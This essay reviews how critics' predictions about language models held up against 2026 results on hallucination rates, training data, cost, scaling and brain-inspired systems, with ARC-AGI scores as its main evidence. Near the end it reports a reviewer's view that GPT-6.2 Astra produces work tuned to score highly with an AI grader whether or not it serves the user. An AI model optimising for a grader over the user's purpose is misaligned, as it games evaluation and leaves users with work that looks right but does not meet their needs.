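The notes OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote during the standard runs suggest how it did this. It invented a compact notation for the positions of objects, the rules of the game and the next few moves. One entry, "rotate=(49,18)", records which point on the screen to press to rotate something. The notation is a symbolic model of a small world and has much in common with the parse graphs that Zhu Songchun wants to build into his agents, but GPT-6 Astra produced it without such a built-in component.

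The games have fixed rules and a definite goal, so they leave out much of what makes real life difficult. ARC Prize calls the results meaningful progress but does not claim that GPT-6 Astra is AGI.

### Hallucination

Hannas and colleagues attributed hallucination to the way neural networks generalise, so they predicted that attempts to fix it would keep failing. They also cited studies in which larger models were more likely to give wrong answers.

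Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests factual knowledge in fields such as law, health and software. The company, which evaluates AI models, defines the hallucination rate as

rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The rate therefore leaves out correct answers and measures how often a model answers wrongly, rather than declining, on the remaining questions. Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, gets 15 wrong and declines 15. Its hallucination rate is 15/30, or 50%, although only 15% of its responses are wrong. A model that answers only 20 correctly, gets 16 wrong and declines 64 has a rate of 20%, even though it gives more wrong answers. A model could get a rate of zero by declining every question, but it would be useless.

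In autumn 2026, two of Google's Gemini 4 models had the lowest rates, at 4%. GPT-6.2 Astra had 59% at its maximum effort setting, and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol had 55%, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

Claude Fable 5.2 has the best factual knowledge, answering 79% of questions correctly. Its net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, is 67, so it gets about 12% of all questions wrong. That is more than half of the questions it doesn't answer correctly. More knowledge reduces errors, but it doesn't train a model to leave a question unanswered instead of guessing.

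Size doesn't determine the rate either. LFM3-1.7B, which has only 1.7 billion parameters, has the next lowest rate after the two Gemini models, at 8%. Artificial Analysis (2026) found in September that OpenAI's rate fell from 92% to 51% with the release of GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2's later rate of 59% may not mean that it is worse, because in October Artificial Analysis removed test questions that had become too easy.

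Other tests give very different figures. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI first published a hallucination rate of 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra and changed it to 2% later the same day. Rates of 2% and 51% can both be accurate if the tests use different questions and definitions, so a hallucination rate means little unless the test is named.

The evidence supports the critics' observation more than their explanation. Leading models still give false answers when they should decline to answer, which is a serious fault in an assistant. But if hallucination were an unavoidable result of how neural networks generalise, no such network should have a rate as low as 4%. Developers can evidently train a model to decline far more often, though some have not. In mathematics, they can also use a program such as Lean to detect errors, but no equivalent exists for most questions of law or medicine.

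### Training data and what a child hears

The gap in training data between language models and children is as large as the critics say. The organisers of BabyLM, a contest for training language models on small amounts of text, estimate that a child encounters fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13. DeepSeek-V4 trained on up to 33 trillion tokens, or roughly 25 trillion words, which is about 250,000 times as many.

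A model also learns things from this text that no child knows, including dozens of programming languages and much of the scientific literature. A fairer question is how much text a model needs to learn what a child learns. BabyLM addresses part of this question by limiting entrants to 100 million words of training text, or 10 million in a harder category. Much of the text is simple, such as children's books and transcribed speech. The tests focus mainly on grammar and understanding. For example, a model should assign a higher probability to "The cats are asleep" than to "The cats is asleep".

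In *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2023), Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues report that the best entries in the first contest outperformed models trained on trillions of words. The winners used an improved transformer. Many other teams tried to imitate childhood by training on easy text before hard text, mostly without success.

The 2024 winner, GPT-BERT, was also a transformer, trained both to predict the next word and to fill in missing ones. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (Hu, Mueller and colleagues, 2024) reports that entries which used more computation tended to score higher, even with the same limit on words. In the category that combined text with images, no entry beat the organisers' baseline models. The 2025 contest limited models to ten passes through their training text, since children don't hear everything repeated many times. It also added a category in which a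 model can learn by interacting with a teacher model.

These results weaken the claim that language models need trillions of words to learn grammar. They don't show that a model could learn mathematics, programming or general knowledge from 100 million words, and no contest entry comes close to a 13-year-old's abilities. The results also give little support to brain-inspired methods, because changes to the transformer and its training worked better than imitating how children learn.

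Language models seem to need less data to learn something new once their main training is finished. In ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra learned unfamiliar games in fewer actions than most people needed, though, like people, it had a great deal of earlier learning to build on. The comparison is uncertain because a developer can train a model on thousands of similar games beforehand, and the score doesn't show how much of this happened. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the view that such models can learn something new only from huge numbers of examples.

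### Falling prices and growing computing power

Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score had been falling about 13-fold a year. Some prices have fallen faster. The cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within 18 months. In November, GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis's overall index at about 15% of the cost per task, less than three months after Astra's release.

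The critics' complaint about cost was reasonable for the best models at any given time, but models with the same abilities soon become cheap, partly because of more efficient attention and low-precision arithmetic.

Total computing power is still growing. Epoch AI found in October that the combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter was doubling about every nine months. When a task becomes cheaper, developers take on harder tasks and serve more people. Advocates of brain-inspired chips can therefore still argue that the industry as a whole needs hardware that uses less energy per operation.

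The most capable models are also expensive compared with people. ARC Prize spent almost $19,000 to run GPT-6 Astra at its best setting. The run covered only some of the benchmark's 135 games, so the cost averaged at least $139 per game. ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed.

ARC Prize also calculated that the energy a player's brain uses in a game would cost 0.067 cents as electricity. Comparing this with the price of using GPT-6 Astra greatly exaggerates the human advantage, because that price also covers chips, buildings and staff. More reasoning does not always cost more. With the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra cost almost $50,000 with reasoning switched off and $26,000 at maximum effort, perhaps because it wasted fewer moves when it reasoned.

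### Whether this was scaling

Zhu argued that "continuing to expand the parameter scale" of existing models could not produce general AI. But developers also added reinforcement learning, gave the models tools and memory, and let them use more computation on each problem. If these additions produced the new abilities, his claim about parameters could still be true.

The effect of memory is the easiest to isolate. Switching to the adapted harness raised GPT-6.2 Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score by 30 points and Gemini 4 Argon's by 48, without any change to the weights. GPT-6 Astra's results also show the effect of longer reasoning. With the standard harness, it scored 35% with reasoning switched off and 63% at maximum effort. With the adapted harness, the scores were 97% and 99%, so longer reasoning hardly mattered once the model could keep its earlier work. (The relationship isn't smooth, since the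 low-effort setting scored only 17.5% with the standard harness.)

The underlying models also improved, so memory alone doesn't explain the progress. OpenAI's standard score rose from 7.8% with GPT-5.6 Sol in July to 62.7% with GPT-6 Astra in September, under the same restrictions.

A model's size alone doesn't determine its score. Moonshot's Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, scored 60.4% on ARC-AGI-2, the harder set of grid puzzles. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 87.2% using a Qwen model from Alibaba with 176 billion parameters, about one sixteenth as many. The two results come from different sets of puzzles, but the gap is large. The gap also indicates how much a language model can gain from the software around it.

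In Frieder's system, several agents independently write and test programs that might turn the input grid into the output grid. Another agent inspects the solutions and revises the answers. For ARC-AGI-3 games, each agent tries short series of actions to test an idea about the rules. It saves confirmed rules, rejected ideas and useful scripts in files, which remain available when the model runs out of room for text. The model's weights are never trained on the test games. This version scored 75.6% on a public leaderboard while running on a single graphics card without internet access.

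Some of Frieder's entries used weights trained further with reinforcement learning, but the system also depended on compression, faster text generation and many other choices. Frieder concludes that there is "no silver bullet", because the performance came from many complementary parts.

The contribution of reinforcement learning is the hardest to measure. OpenAI attributes GPT-6 Astra's gain to its work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, but doesn't say how much each contributed. Nobody outside OpenAI can retrain GPT-6 Astra with one part removed, as outsiders could with HRM. Pretraining still seems to matter a great deal. Faisal reports that a 76-million-parameter model trained from scratch scored 35.7% on ARC-AGI-2, which is impressive for its size but less than half the score of Frieder's system.

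ARC Prize considers the reasoning systems that followed o1 a new technology, as important as the invention of language models. On that view, bigger pretrained models were not enough and progress required a new idea, much as the critics had said.

Supporters of scaling define it more broadly. In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, the reinforcement-learning researcher Rich Sutton argued that general methods, mainly search and learning, eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge because they can use ever more computation. By that definition, reinforcement learning and longer reasoning are forms of scaling. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, applies the phrase "bitter lesson" to robots too, after GPT-6.2 Astra doubled the previous best score on a robotics benchmark.

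Either definition can be made broad enough to fit any result. If every improvement in training counts as a new recipe, no success of language models could refute the critics. If scaling means anything that uses more computation, it includes HRM's 16 passes through the same layers. The original predictions are more informative. Zhu's statement was only about parameters, and the results since then neither confirm nor refute it, because no leading developer has relied on parameters alone. Hannas and colleagues made the broader claim that chain-of-thought, which they thought was the method behind o1, left the underlying problem unsolved. Their prediction was about the new recipe, so they can't defend it by saying that the recipe changed.

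### Brain-inspired systems on the same tests

ARC Prize's table lists 38 entries from June to November 2026, and none of them is a spiking network, a simulated brain or a value-driven agent like Tong Tong. SpikingBrain's developers evaluated it on standard language tests instead, and it mostly trailed Qwen.

HRM is one exception, since its developers chose ARC-AGI as their main test. Another is AlexNot, a program which Case and Danger based on principles from cognitive science and describe in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*. It searches for short programs that explain the examples, and contains no neural network. It is weak brain-inspired AI because its design draws on global workspace theory, which describes the mind as many specialised processes that share information through a common workspace.

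The small systems in the table were scored on public puzzles, while the two large language models were scored on puzzles that ARC Prize keeps mostly private.

| System | Type | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRM | Brain-inspired network, 27 million parameters | 40.3% | 5.0% |
| Tiny Recursive Model | HRM's successor without the biology | 44.6% | 7.8% |
| Vakde's model | Small conventional transformer | 44% | 7% |
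| AlexNot | Symbolic program based on cognitive science | – | 13.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Chinese language model | 94.5% | 78.1% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | American language model | 98.5% | 95.8% |

HRM is a tiny network trained on puzzles and GPT-6.2 Astra is a huge general model, so we can learn little about brain inspiration by comparing them. A better comparison is the ordinary transformer in the third row, which Vakde trained from scratch in an hour and a half on one consumer graphics card (*44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*). Like HRM, it learned from the puzzles' demonstration pairs, including those of the test puzzles, and it scored slightly higher without any brain-like design.

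AlexNot is more encouraging for the critics. It needed only 30 seconds of ordinary processor time per puzzle, at a cost of $0.000035. When Case and Danger combined it with the neural system that had won the 2025 contest, the combination scored 31.5% on the contest's leaderboard, up from the neural system's 24%. This supports Zhang Yaqin's idea that language models and explicit knowledge can complement each other. But by December 2026 four teams had passed 85%, and the winner had reached 91.25%. Case and Danger don't want the field to return to purely symbolic AI.

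The highest-scoring Chinese language model in ARC Prize's table, a DeepSeek model from October, scored 5.8% on ARC-AGI-3, far behind the leading American models. Frieder's result suggests that better software around a Chinese model could close much of that gap.

### What critics can still argue

The critics' best remaining evidence is the amount of data used to train language models. A human brain learns language, physical skills and social judgement with a tiny fraction of the text, and keeps learning afterwards. Vakde, who works with transformers, calls learning from few examples the most important problem in AI.

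Judgement is another weak point. Mowshowitz finds that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but often fails to understand what the user wants. He also thinks it is too good at producing work that an AI grader will score highly, whether or not it serves the user's purpose. This fits Zhu's complaint that the models have no values of their own. But Mowshowitz also quotes results from the research firm SemiAnalysis in which the same model scored 37.6% for alignment on a set of professional tasks, four times the previous best, partly because it asked for permission before acting. That score is still low enough to be consistent with Zhu's criticism.

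Critics can also say that the models have succeeded mainly on problems that others had already defined. Bernhard Riemann stated his hypothesis in 1859, and each ARC-AGI-3 game has a goal, though the player has to find it. Faisal reports that ARC Prize sees an "invention gap" between applying known ideas and creating new ones, and that it plans to test this with ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027.

Supporters of scaling reply that critics have repeatedly mistaken temporary weaknesses for permanent ones. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from less than 1% to 100% in eight months. Its designers had expected machines to take longer to match people's efficient use of actions. Supporters can also argue that wasteful training matters less than it seems, since developers train a model once and then use it many times.

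That record is a good reason to distrust claims that language models will never do something, but it comes mostly from tasks whose results can be checked automatically. Lean can check a proof and a game records a win, which gives reinforcement learning a clear signal. Nobody has a comparable check for whether a research question is worth asking or whether an action served a person's real interests. If the models improve just as quickly in those areas, little will be left of the critics' case except the argument about data. If they don't, there will be a clearer reason to build an agent with built-in values or a better way of learning from experience.
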